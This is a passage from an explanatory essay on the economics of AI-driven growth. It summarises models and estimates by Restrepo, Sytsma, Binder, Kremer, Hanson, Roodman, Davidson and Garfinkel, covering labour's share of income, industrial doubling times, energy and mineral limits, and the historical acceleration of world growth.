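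Garicano concludes that people become redundant only if AI can work alone, compute is abundant and new problems are expensive to prepare. The last condition may not protect people for long, since AGI could presumably do much of the preparation. Legal responsibility is harder to hand over to AI, and Garicano cites it as one reason radiologists are still involved in every case.

### From multiplying to adding

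*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) examines what happens in the long run if AI can always work without people. In its model, AGI is the ability to do every kind of work, including physical work through machines, with a finite amount of compute. Some jobs may still take too much compute to be worth automating.

Restrepo distinguishes essential work, which he calls "bottleneck" work, from supplementary work. Essential work has to expand for the economy to keep growing, or its price rises without limit. Likely examples include energy, food production, logistics and science. The economy can keep growing with a fixed amount of supplementary work, which might include hospitality, literature and perhaps academic economics.

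AI eventually takes on all essential work because compute keeps growing and the number of people doesn't keep up. If only people did some essential job, that job would become a weak link, and its price would rise until firms found it worthwhile to use compute. People might still do the same job alongside AI. Leaving aside supplementary work that AI never takes over, output then becomes

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

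where $Q$ is compute, $H$ is the compute it would take to replace all human work, and $A$ is the output from each unit of compute. Before AGI, people and computers might instead have multiplied each other's effect, as in $Y = A\,Q^{1/2}H^{1/2}$.

Suppose $Q$ is 99 times as large as $H$. If half of all people stopped working, output would fall by 29 percent under the older equation but by only 0.5 percent under the new one. This small drop is why Restrepo writes that people would not be missed.

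Labour's share of income becomes $H/(Q+H)$. If compute starts out equal to human work and doubles every year, that share falls from 50 percent to 3 percent after five years and 0.1 percent after ten. Growth rises from 50 percent a year to nearly 100 percent, and all of it comes from compute if the number of people stays constant.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that this may be some way off. They are $10^{16}$ to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain and about $10^{21}$ for all the world's computers, the latter based on an estimate for early 2023. Eight billion brains would then have 80,000 to 8 million times the capacity of those computers. If compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year, the recent rate that Epoch AI reports, it would match the capacity of those brains between about 2035 and 2040. AI could overtake people much sooner if it needed less compute than a brain for the same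 work, as it already does in arithmetic.

Wages wouldn't fall to zero, because a person's work saves compute that firms can use elsewhere. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, since workers could always produce among themselves as they did before. This holds only if labour and compute are the only scarce resources. If land or minerals were scarce too, workers would have to compete with AI firms for them.

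Using AI for science raises growth further. If $g_Q$ is the growth rate of compute, output grows at

$$g_Y = g_Q\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ now measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With $\beta = 3$, which corresponds to the return to research of one third for the whole economy, 30 percent growth in compute produces 40 percent growth in output. The additional 10 points come from better technology.

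Growth is steady in this model, and Restrepo concludes that automating science need not lead to a singularity. But that conclusion depends on treating the growth of compute as given. If firms reinvested a fixed share of output in compute, better technology would raise output and make compute grow faster. Economic growth would then accelerate without limit, as in the models where AI workers and research reinforce each other.

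### Doubts about abundant compute and human services

One of the main concerns of Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) in *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, is the supply of compute. They point out that the performance of ordinary processors improved by 52 percent a year around 2000 but by only 4 percent a year between 2015 and 2018. If chips and algorithms stopped improving, ten times as much compute would cost about ten times as much. But the processor figures are old, and AI chips have kept improving for longer. Better algorithms also improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have.

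Thompson and colleagues also argue that people may remain cheaper than AI long after AI can do their work. They cite a study of tasks that computer vision could already do, which found that people would remain cost-effective for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls a thousandfold in ten years, so this finding can apply only to tasks that are now extremely expensive to automate. For example, a custom vision system that saved a small bakery a few minutes of work a day might cost far more than the wages for that time.

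Researchers also disagree about services that people want from other people. Restrepo assumes that enough compute can make up for any lack of a human touch. He suggests that few people would insist on a human therapist if they could have the equivalent of a team of the world's best, always available. Thompson and colleagues doubt that compute can replace the human element in sport. But they think output could keep growing even if AI doesn't take over every task, as long as it takes over enough of them.

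That is true only if the remaining human services are supplementary. The services in the earlier example eventually brought growth below today's rate. They count as essential under Restrepo's definition, because their price would rise without limit. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite evidence that people shift their spending towards health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. If people insist that humans provide much of this, their preference could limit growth even with unlimited compute.

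They are also less confident that workers would gain. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy that has no AI, but today's economy is already partly automated. Wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job, and the owners of AI might gain enough political power to keep pay below the value of what workers produce.

### Tools and agents in RAND's simulations

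*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a 2025 report by Tobias Sytsma for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much the economic effects of AI that assists people differ from those of AI that replaces them. In the "tool economy" scenario, AI makes each human researcher 10 to 90 percent more productive but can't work alone. In the "agent economy" scenario, AI systems also work as independent researchers and as ordinary workers, each at least as productive as a person, and firms can create more of them by buying compute. Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations of the period from 2025 to 2045, varying the uncertain assumptions.

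| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1 |
| AI as tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| AI as agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

A few extreme simulations raise the average for agents considerably. At the median growth rates, the agent economy in 2045 would be about 1.7 times as large as the tool economy.

The estimate for tools is probably too low. Sytsma assumes that they help researchers, who make up about 0.5 percent of the workforce, but not accountants, nurses or builders. If tools also raised everyone else's output by 20 percent over the two decades, they would add about 1.1 percentage points to annual growth instead of 0.2. The simulations also fix the benefit to researchers at the start, although better tools could keep increasing it.

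The estimate for agents depends mostly on how many agents a given amount of compute can support, which varies a thousandfold between simulations, and on the share of GDP that goes into compute, which varies from 0.3 to 10 percent. Little evidence exists for either range. In about 2 percent of the simulations, agents were so few or so inefficient that the tool economy grew slightly faster. Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and that the economy adjusts to them without disruption, so the results are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast.

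Sytsma finds that growth takes off only when agents make up at least 90 percent of researchers, and suggests that partial adoption may bring only a small part of the benefit. Much of this threshold is arithmetic. If agents are half of all researchers, there are twice as many researchers as there would be without AI. At 90 percent there are ten times as many, and at 99 percent a hundred times as many. Going from 50 to 90 percent therefore increases research effort fivefold. The simulations with the most AI researchers probably also have the most AI workers in the rest of the economy.

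AI agents could make up most researchers without people having to leave research. If every human researcher directed a hundred agents, agents would make up 99 percent of researchers, and a person would still be in charge of every project.

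## How fast factories, chips and power plants could multiply

Growth models don't specify how long factories, power plants and robots would take to double their own numbers. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, estimates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a four-article series, that a fully automated economy using today's production methods could double its physical output about once a year. He based the estimate on American industrial statistics. This rate is an upper limit for an economy devoted to growth. Today's economy would need several years to approach it, and slow power projects and permits could keep growth well below it for longer.

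### A two-industry example

Suppose an economy has only two industries. Machine factories that produce $100 of machines a year need $50 worth of machines to work with, and use up $50 of materials. The mines and smelters that supply those materials need another $75 worth of machines. Robots and AI systems do all the work and count as machines. In total, $125 of machines produce $100 of new ones a year, or 80 percent of the stock. If 10 percent of the stock wears out each year, the growth rate is

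$$g = \frac{100}{50+75} - 0.10 = 0.70$$

New machines immediately help to make others, so a rate of 0.70 compounds to a doubling in about a year. (The 80 percent is the $B$ of the AK model, in an economy that saves everything.)

Real factories take time to build. With a delay of $T$ years, the machines that enter service today come from the smaller economy of $T$ years ago, so

$$g = 0.80\,e^{-gT} - 0.10$$

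| Delay before new machines work | Growth rate | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 1.0 years |
| 3 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 0.42 | 1.6 years |
| 2 years | 0.32 | 2.2 years |
| 5 years | 0.20 | 3.5 years |

Wear and consumption slow growth too. If a third of the machines wore out each year, as the chips in a data centre might, the economy would take 1.5 years to double even without delays. If half the output of the machine factories went to consumers, doubling would take 2.3 years.

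### From two industries to 398

Binder makes the same calculation for 398 industries. The US government's input-output tables for 2017 record what each industry buys from every other, and companion tables record its equipment, buildings and wear. In simplified notation, the outputs of all industries, $x$, have to satisfy

$$x = Mx + Dx + gCx$$

where $M$ contains the materials each industry uses per dollar of output, $D$ the replacements for worn-out capital, and $C$ the capital it needs. Only one mix of industries lets all of them grow together at the highest possible rate. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find it in the 1930s.

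In that mix, machinery rises from 1.1 percent of output today to 17 percent, and construction from 4.7 percent to nearly 20 percent, while most consumer services disappear. Robots make up only 1.4 percent and data centres 0.5 percent.

The table gives the doubling time in years as Binder adds one complication after another. "Round the clock" still allows for maintenance.

| Included in the calculation | Factories keep current hours | Factories run round the clock |
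|---|---|---|
| Free labour, everything reinvested | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Delays of 6 months for buildings, 1 month for equipment | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume roughly half of what could be reinvested | 3.0 | 2.2 |

Binder assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how many hours they run. If wear instead rose in proportion to use, the growth rate with machines running around the clock would fall by only about 2.5 percentage points.

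The result also holds outside the United States. If labour were free, Germany's industries could double in 1.8 years and France's in one year, though these estimates use less detailed data.

Other production methods might be faster. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes offices and other things only human workers need, makes equipment cheaper and shorter-lived, and brings back older methods that used more labour and less machinery. Doubling then takes four to eight months. But he also assumes that regulation causes no delays, and he is unsure how far engineers could reduce the durability of equipment.

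### What the estimate takes for granted

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder starts from AI that can do all productive work and robots that can carry it out. He argues that such AI would soon lead to the robots, because an AI able to do every remote job could also control a robot, and industrial arms are already stronger and more precise than human arms.

Binder also assumes that these workers are cheap. He puts the cost of a robot body at $30,000, although humanoid robots now cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and assumes that each one does the work of about four people by running day and night. He assumes that a server, with its share of a data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers, or $3,300 per worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's assumptions imply $37,500 per worker. Both calculations assume that a human brain performs $10^{15}$ operations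 a second, but Binder assumes newer chips that run all week.

By Binder's figures, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at current factory hours, although he writes that even a rise this large would not affect growth significantly.

The fastest growth rates also require people to consume none of the output. Americans now consume about four fifths of what they produce. Binder thinks competition between firms and between countries would push investment up, since anyone who invested less would soon fall behind. Military rivalry may have that effect, but voters who had lost their jobs might insist that a larger share go to consumption.

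Binder's figures measure physical output, not GDP, and the Baumol effect could hold back GDP. He argues that weak links such as childcare wouldn't stop factories from multiplying. That is true, but it doesn't show how fast the whole economy would grow.

### Starting from today's economy

An economy can't switch to the fastest mix immediately. Suppose only $10 of the two-industry economy's $125 of machines were in machine factories. The economy would produce $20 of machines in the first year and lose $12.50 to wear, so its stock would grow by 6 percent. But if all the new machines went into machine factories, the factories' output would nearly triple within a year.

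The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models this process across 71 industries, with consumption kept at or above its present level. In this model, machinery and metals double within months. Energy is the slowest of the critical industries to grow because it is already large and needs a lot of capital, so Binder uses it as a proxy for the size of the economy.

If people save half of GDP and new capital takes six months to start working, energy output doubles in 4.3 years (about 17 percent growth a year) and doubles again in another 2.3 (about 35 percent a year). With 30 percent saving and a one-year delay, the first doubling takes 6.7 years, or 11 percent a year. Both saving rates are higher than American private investment, which is now about 18 percent of GDP. Even in the favourable case, energy output would take more than four years to reach the 30 percent annual growth rate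 that usually defines explosive growth, and this assumes that factories run round the clock from the start.

### Energy

Lemoine (2025), in *Energy and Growth*, argues that only a manufactured source of energy, such as solar panels, can fuel long-run growth. The panels must either return far more energy than it takes to make them or be built by robots that are themselves built with robots and energy.

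Today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them. If the number of panels doubled every year, making new ones would therefore use about 69 percent of the panels' output. A panel that lasts 25 years eventually generates many times the energy used to make it, but in a fast-growing economy most panels are too new to have done so.

Oil would run short first. Binder estimates that doubling the world's capital stock would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels of oil, which is 19 to 27 years of current production and about half or more of the oil that remains. Natural gas would last longer and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would be disastrous for the climate.

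Replacing fossil fuels would slow growth. If we ignore construction delays and consumption, the round-the-clock economy would double every 1.5 years on solar power with four hours of battery storage, or every 1.4 years on nuclear power, at projected 2030 costs. The solar figure is probably too optimistic, because four hours of storage would not keep factories running through the night.

Better technology could relax this limit. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* describes very light solar panels that last only a year. Together with storage and 1,000 kilometres of transmission, they could in principle double every 16 days, even allowing for the factories that make them. But the design needs a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes at scale, and the calculation doesn't show that robots, chips or vehicles could multiply as quickly.

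### Minerals and land

Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use. Doubling the world's capital stock would require roughly as much again, or 35 years of mining at the current rate. The copper content of ore would fall from about 0.5 to 0.37 percent, which would make mining more expensive but still feasible. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, and iron is plentiful. Binder estimates that worse ores would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Opening that many mines quickly would be harder, and his calculation allows only six months to build them.

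The amount of land limits solar power, even if mining improves. Covering all of the world's land with panels of the design described in the fourth part would supply about 6,000 terawatts, some 330 times what the world uses now. An economy that doubled every year would reach that limit in a little over eight years, so solar power on Earth could support a very large expansion but not decades of annual doubling.

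### Chip plants

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that an AI able to do all digital office work at ten times human speed might not make advanced chip production grow much faster over the following decade. That AI has no robots, so the argument doesn't directly contradict Binder's result, but AI without robots may well come first.

Binder doubts that chips would hold back an economy already organised for growth, because they make up a small share of its capital and firms could offset long lead times by building more chip plants. He acknowledges that he hasn't investigated this in detail, and that his data could hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry.

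An input's small share of total cost is weak evidence that its supply is easy to expand. A cheap part can still be essential, as when the failure of a rubber seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Input-output tables record average purchases from whole industries, so they can't show whether a shortage of one specialised machine would delay all the others.

### How long construction takes now

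Current building times range from months to a decade. The table's factory estimates come from Denain and Rivière's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026). The range for data centres comes from *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes sites that Epoch AI follows by satellite, and the power figures come from *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*.

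| Project | Typical time |
|---|---|
| New factory in China | 10 to 12 months, 6 to 9 at best |
| New factory in most Western countries | 2 years or more |
| Very large data centre | just over 1 year to 3.6 years |
| American solar, wind or battery project, with permits | about 5 years |
| New order for a gas turbine | delivery in the early 2030s |
| Transmission line | about 10 years |

The computing capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. That is faster than the whole economy grows in Binder's analysis, but it covers only the largest site at any given time. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than the current largest until the second half of 2027.

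SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), based on satellite images of 138 projects, found that building times had fallen by five months. That figure covers only projects that break ground, so it leaves out sites still waiting for electricity. In Ohio, the utility AEP had to pause new connections for data centres because power supply couldn't keep up.

Running the AI may need less power than these delays suggest. By Binder's figures, about 15 gigawatts of servers could do the mental work of all 165 million American workers. At the $44 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, those servers would cost about $670 billion. But if a brain performs ten times as many operations as Binder assumes, the servers would need 150 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts 30 gigawatts at about 90 percent of Britain's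 generating capacity. Factories, mines and smelters would need far more power as they multiplied, and power projects that take five years would directly slow their growth.

### While robots are scarce

The world produced about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Output has been doubling every six months, but Denain and Rivière don't trust that trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers want the robots for research or marketing. Current production of precision gears for robot joints would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year.

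They ask what would happen if robots suddenly became useful for most manual work at the end of 2027. They consider annual production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids by the end of 2030 clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. The estimate excludes help from the robots themselves, which could speed up later rounds of production.

Denain and Rivière estimate that producing 10 million humanoid robots a year would take only about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 factory staff. If each robot did the work of four people, a year's output would add the equivalent of 40 million workers, and four years' output would roughly match the American workforce. Until there were that many robots, people would have to do much of the work on power plants, mines and chip factories. Binder expects factory employment to rise for a while as investors compete for construction workers and machinery.

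He also argues that if only one task in twenty still needed people, moving everyone into it would let output grow 20-fold. That works for jobs people can learn quickly, but if the missing workers are high-voltage electricians, training them could take longer than the first doubling.

A project waiting for a permit, unlike one under construction, ties up no steel or machinery, so developers could apply early. But if approval took five years and the economy doubled every year, they would have to apply now for enough power plants to supply an economy 32 times as large as today's. The number of applications would also double every year, so human officials could keep up only if they spent less and less time on each decision.

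Vasco Grilo, sharing an interview with Binder in Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is. For example, we can't tell from industrial tables what governments will permit.

Binder expects regulation to delay the expansion without stopping it, since any state or country that allowed it would soon be much richer than its neighbours. Data centre companies already favour places such as Texas, which has plenty of natural gas and lighter regulation. But a whole industrial economy is harder to relocate than a data centre. A place that allowed the expansion but couldn't produce its own ore, chips and machine tools would still depend on how quickly its suppliers' governments approved new mines and factories.

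## The long record of accelerating world growth

Binder's calculations would allow the world economy to double in a year, which has never happened. But growth of 3 percent a year would once have seemed just as unlikely, because for most of history output took centuries to double. Some researchers think that growth sped up because the economy got larger, and that AI could restart that process. Others think the evidence from before 1500 is too poor to support this.

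### Two thousand years of estimates

The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated world output and population back to the year 1. The growth rates below come from Maddison (2003), *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*, and the doubling times follow from his totals.

| Period | Growth of world GDP per year | Growth of world population per year | Time for GDP to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.01% | 0.01% | 5,400 years |
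| 1000–1500 | 0.15% | 0.10% | 460 years |
| 1500–1820 | 0.32% | 0.27% | 215 years |
| 1820–1870 | 0.93% | 0.40% | 74 years |
| 1870–1913 | 2.11% | 0.80% | 33 years |
| 1913–1950 | 1.82% | 0.93% | 38 years |
| 1950–1973 | 4.90% | 1.93% | 14 years |
| 1973–2001 | 3.05% | 1.62% | 23 years |

Until 1820, most of the growth went into feeding more people. World output rose nearly sevenfold between the years 1 and 1820, but income per person rose by only half.

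Maddison calls the figures before 1820 more conjectural than the later ones. The figures for the year 1 put income per person between $400 and $450 a year in every region of the world, so the GDP estimate is little more than a population estimate multiplied by a constant. According to What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), Maddison drew heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for the period before 1500. Most of the studies below rely on the same atlas, so their population estimates are not independent, and their agreement about ancient growth is weaker evidence than it seems.

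### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained the acceleration with a loop. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the land feed more people, and the larger population has ideas faster still. (Kremer published his model of weak links in the same year.)

Suppose that $P$ people with technology $A$ work a fixed amount of land:

$$Y = A P^{1-\gamma}$$

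Here $\gamma$ is the share of income that goes to landowners, perhaps a third in a farming economy. Income per person is $AP^{-\gamma}$, so it falls as the land gets more crowded. Kremer assumes that population grows until income is back at subsistence level. A 1 percent improvement in technology then feeds $1/\gamma$, or 3, percent more people, which gives $g_P = g_A/\gamma$. He also assumes that everyone has the same chance of inventing something, so technology improves at a rate proportional to population, $g_A = \nu P$. Together these give

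$$g_P = kP, \qquad k = \frac{\nu}{\gamma}$$

In ordinary exponential growth, the growth rate stays the same as the population rises. In Kremer's model, doubling the population doubles the growth rate. He estimated that each additional billion people raised population growth by about 0.52 percentage points a year. At that rate, going from 1 to 2 billion people takes 95 years, from 2 to 4 billion takes 48, and from 4 to 8 billion takes 24. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many of them fit into 191 years. The exact solution is

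$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1/P_0 - kt}$$

where $P_0$ is the starting population. The denominator reaches zero after $1/(kP_0)$ years, and population becomes infinite.

Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve in 1960 and announced, presumably as a joke, that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Instead, the population growth rate peaked in the late 1960s and has since fallen by about half.

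For most of history, though, Kremer's equation fits his data well. Across 37 periods going back a million years, population size accounted for 92 percent of the variation in its growth rate, or 62 percent when he gave longer periods more weight.

Kremer also used a natural experiment. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut several regions off from one another for about 10,000 years. If larger populations produce more ideas, larger regions should have advanced faster. Kremer set $k$ to match the Old World, and the table compares the model's predictions with population densities around 1500.

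| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Europe, Asia and Africa | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |

The people of Flinders Island, which is smaller still, had died out. Kremer notes that if technology had nothing to do with population, the chance of all five regions ranking in order of size would be 1 in 120. But larger landmasses also had more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which could produce the same ranking. The model also fits the numbers poorly, predicting less than a sixth of the actual density in the Americas. Matching the Old World takes a $k$ about six times as high as Kremer's estimate from world population.

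### When richer families had fewer children

World population took about 110 years to grow from 1 to 2 billion and another 44 to reach 4 billion, fairly close to the times in the model. The next doubling, to 8 billion, took 48 years, twice as long as in the model.

In Kremer's explanation of the slowdown, technology eventually improved too quickly for population growth to keep up, so income began to rise above subsistence. At first, richer families raised more children. At higher incomes they had fewer, partly because education cost more and parents' time had become more valuable. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, dates this change to about 1880. After that, ideas still raised output, but higher output no longer led to more people who could have ideas.

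The break can explain why growth at the technological frontier stopped accelerating. In semi-endogenous growth theory, growth keeps accelerating only if higher output makes the research workforce grow faster.

AI could restore that link. Davidson argues that if AI systems can replace people in research and production, firms can spend extra output on more AI systems, which then produce more ideas. This loop could run much faster than the old one. Human populations have rarely grown by more than 3 or 4 percent a year, and a child takes two decades to become a researcher, whereas a company can copy an AI researcher as soon as it has the chips. But the old loop added people who could do every kind of work. If AI systems could do only some of it, the remaining tasks would still limit growth.

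### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson doubts that growth accelerated smoothly. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models world output as growing at a steady rate for a long time and then switching to a much faster one. In his preferred version, output doubled every 224,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 909 years under farming, and it will double every 6.3 years once the shift to industry is complete.

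Each new growth mode was roughly 150 to 250 times as fast as the one before. If the next jump were as large, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought such a change was likely within a century and suggested computers that replace most human labour as one possible cause.

A doubling time of weeks is hard to believe, since even the fastest industrial economy that Binder describes takes about four months to double. Hanson also tried a simpler model, which fits the data almost as well and puts the next doubling time anywhere from 18 days to 4 years. Both forecasts depend on a handful of past jumps being a fair sample of what comes next.

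The preferred version has already made one wrong prediction. It places the midpoint of the shift from farming to industry in 2020, which implies world growth of nearly 6 percent a year around then. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman, 2020) gives figures that show output doubling between 2000 and 2019, or growing 3.7 percent a year. The simpler model has predicted better. Fitted only to data up to 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold over the following century, and the actual increase was 37-fold.

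### Roodman's model of chance and acceleration

Roodman returned to smooth acceleration but added chance, so that a plague or a lucky run of inventions could change everything that followed. Leaving out the random part, his equation is

$$g_Y = sY^{B}$$

where $s$ is a constant. If $B$ is 0, growth is steady. If $B$ is 1, growth is proportional to the size of the economy, as population growth is in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 eventually makes output infinite. Using estimates of world output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, Roodman put $B$ at about 0.55, which means that growth doubles whenever output rises about 3.5-fold.

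Chance matters a great deal in this model. In one simulated history, output took off by 3000 BCE, while in others it still hadn't by the year 5000. But when the model starts from the actual economy of 2019, the median date is 2043 for growth of 30 percent a year and 2047 for infinite output.

Roodman tested the model by fitting it to the data up to a given date and then simulating the next step. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 percent of the simulations. It was also unusually high compared with the simulations in 1870 and 1913, and it has been unusually low at every date since 1990. If the model were right, its errors would be scattered at random, so Roodman concluded that it can't fully account for a change as large and sudden as the Industrial Revolution.

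The model's recent errors affect its forecast the most. Davidson later pointed out that its median growth rate for 2020 was 7 percent, about twice the actual rate. In the model, each doubling of the growth rate takes roughly half as long as the one before, so starting at 7 percent skips the slow doubling from 3.5 percent. When Davidson started the model at 3.5 percent instead, the median date for 30 percent growth moved from 2043 to about 2075. Starting at 2 percent, the usual rate in the richest countries, moved it to about 2110.

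Roodman takes the infinite output projected for 2043 or 2047 as a sign that the model has gone beyond the conditions in which it works, not as a prediction. For example, the model assumes that inventions spread instantly, while real ones take time to adopt. In another version, which included natural resources that the economy could use up, output collapsed instead of exploding. He recommends treating the projections as "stimulants to our imaginations" and as evidence that the economy's long-run path is unstable, which could mean a boom, a crash or both.

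### How Davidson used the record

Davidson asked whether economics gave good reason to rule out growth above 30 percent a year before 2100. The long record suggests caution about ruling it out, because growth has sped up so much. On Roodman's data, world growth took more than 6,000 years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year and only about 500 more to reach 3 percent. The recent past alone suggests the opposite, since income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years.

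Davidson gave more weight to the steady recent trend when looking at the near future, because its data are newer and better, and more weight to the long acceleration when looking further ahead. He used the loop between people and ideas to explain both trends, and argued that AI could bring the acceleration back. He concluded that explosive growth this century is "plausible but far from certain". He also considered stagnation plausible, because population growth is slowing and growth in the number of researchers may slow too.

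Davidson cites a survey in which every economist thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by an average of less than 5 percent a year until 2100. He gives this limited weight because the survey showed the economists growth rates only for the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI.

### Guesswork about the ancient world

*Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (Garfinkel, 2020) examined the older data and found very little support for a long acceleration. As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BCE came from a single speculative paragraph in a much older book. He thinks a one-time rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution fits the evidence at least as well.

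The evidence for early acceleration depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so annual population growth rose from 0.037 percent in the first period to 0.061 percent in the second. If Maddison's figures of 231 million for the year 1 and 438 million for 1500 replace Kremer's, growth barely changes, from 0.041 to 0.043 percent. If the true number in the year 1 was 255 million, 50 percent more than in Kremer's table, growth slowed.

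Garfinkel also found that Kremer's model may not predict acceleration if its parameters come from recent data. When the idea production function allows for ideas getting harder to find, population growth is proportional to $P^{\lambda-\gamma(1-\phi)}$ and accelerates only if the exponent is positive. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\phi = -2$, the values that fit the modern American economy, and a land share $\gamma$ of one third, the exponent is zero and growth is steady. With a land share of one tenth, which Kremer also considers, the exponent is 0.7 and growth still accelerates.

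Roodman replied that the important question is whether $B$ is above 0, and that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether it is 1. He also objected that nobody can say which story fits better without a precise model of the random errors. But he agreed that growth may have risen in bursts, which he noted would not rule out another burst. Hanson's model consists of such bursts, and its forecast is even more extreme.

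Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, accepted that the data for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to show acceleration. He still preferred the continuous version, because a series of separate eras requires more parameters and growth clearly kept rising after 1500, when the data are better. Garfinkel answered that a single transition lasting a few centuries would look the same. When he fitted a version of Roodman's equation to population before 1700, he got an exponent between about −0.2 and 0.5, so the early data fit both steady growth and considerable acceleration.

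Researchers agree that world economic growth sped up after 1500. The world economy grew about ten times as fast in the second half of the twentieth century as it did between 1500 and 1820, so a tenfold rise in growth has happened before, although it took well over a century. But if that rise was a single event, it is little evidence of how likely another one is, and the case for an AI-driven growth explosion has to depend on theory and on evidence about AI itself.

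As Davidson noted, Roodman's model describes an economy in which more output leads to more people, which has not been true since the late nineteenth century. The model might describe what happens after AI workers restore that link, but it can't predict when they will, so better ancient data would not settle when such an explosion might begin.

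## Past episodes of fast growth and slow adoption

Growth estimates for the last three centuries are much better than for the ancient world, and economists know roughly what caused each burst of growth. The United States during the Second World War and several East Asian countries afterwards grew by around 10 percent a year or more, partly for reasons that could also apply to AGI. Steam power, electricity and computers raised growth much less, and only after firms spent decades reorganising around them.

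### The Industrial Revolution

Britain was the first country where machines took over much of the work people had done with their muscles. The change was fastest in cotton. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated in 1985 that British cotton output grew by almost 13 percent a year in the 1780s, enough to more than triple it in a decade. The economy as a whole grew far more slowly. The table gives annual growth in percent, taken from Broadberry (2022), in *British Economic Growth and Development*.

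| Period | Farm output | Industrial output | GDP | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1700–1759 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| 1759–1801 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.44 |
| 1801–1851 | 0.74 | 3.00 | 2.10 | 0.74 |

Even in the fastest of these periods, output per worker rose by only about 45 percent in fifty years. In *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, Crafts and Mills (2016) also see faster growth in industrial output as the defining feature of the Industrial Revolution. They find that growth in GDP per person had already begun to speed up in the 1660s.

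Cotton made little difference at first because the industry was small. An industry that makes up 1 percent of the economy and grows by 13 percent a year adds only 0.13 percentage points to GDP growth. Steam power also made little difference at first. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) reports Crafts's finding that the gains from steam came only after 1830, about 60 years after James Watt patented his improved engine, because few industries used steam at first. An AI industry could also expand very quickly for years before it had much effect on GDP.

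Growth may have sped up mainly because the economy came to depend less on land. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson concluded this in 2025 from centuries of English data on wages, population, rents and capital. Before 1600, wages rose only when the population fell and fewer people shared the same fields. Between 1750 and 1800 the population grew by about 45 percent, which in medieval times would have cut wages by more than a quarter. Instead, wages stagnated and land rents barely rose. Coal probably explains this, because it replaced firewood and animal power, which both needed land. Fernihough and O'Rourke found in 2020 that nearby coalfields helped European cities grow, but only after 1750.

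Kremer's equation for a farming economy gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Income per person grows at the rate $g_A - \gamma g_P$, where $g_A$ is productivity growth, $g_P$ is population growth and $\gamma$ is land's share of income. The British population grew by 1.34 percent a year in the first half of the nineteenth century. Crowding would therefore have taken 0.45 percentage points off annual growth in income per person with a land share of one third, but only 0.13 with a share of one tenth. The difference of about 0.3 points is large relative to actual growth of 0.74 percent, though far below the 30 percent that usually defines explosive growth.

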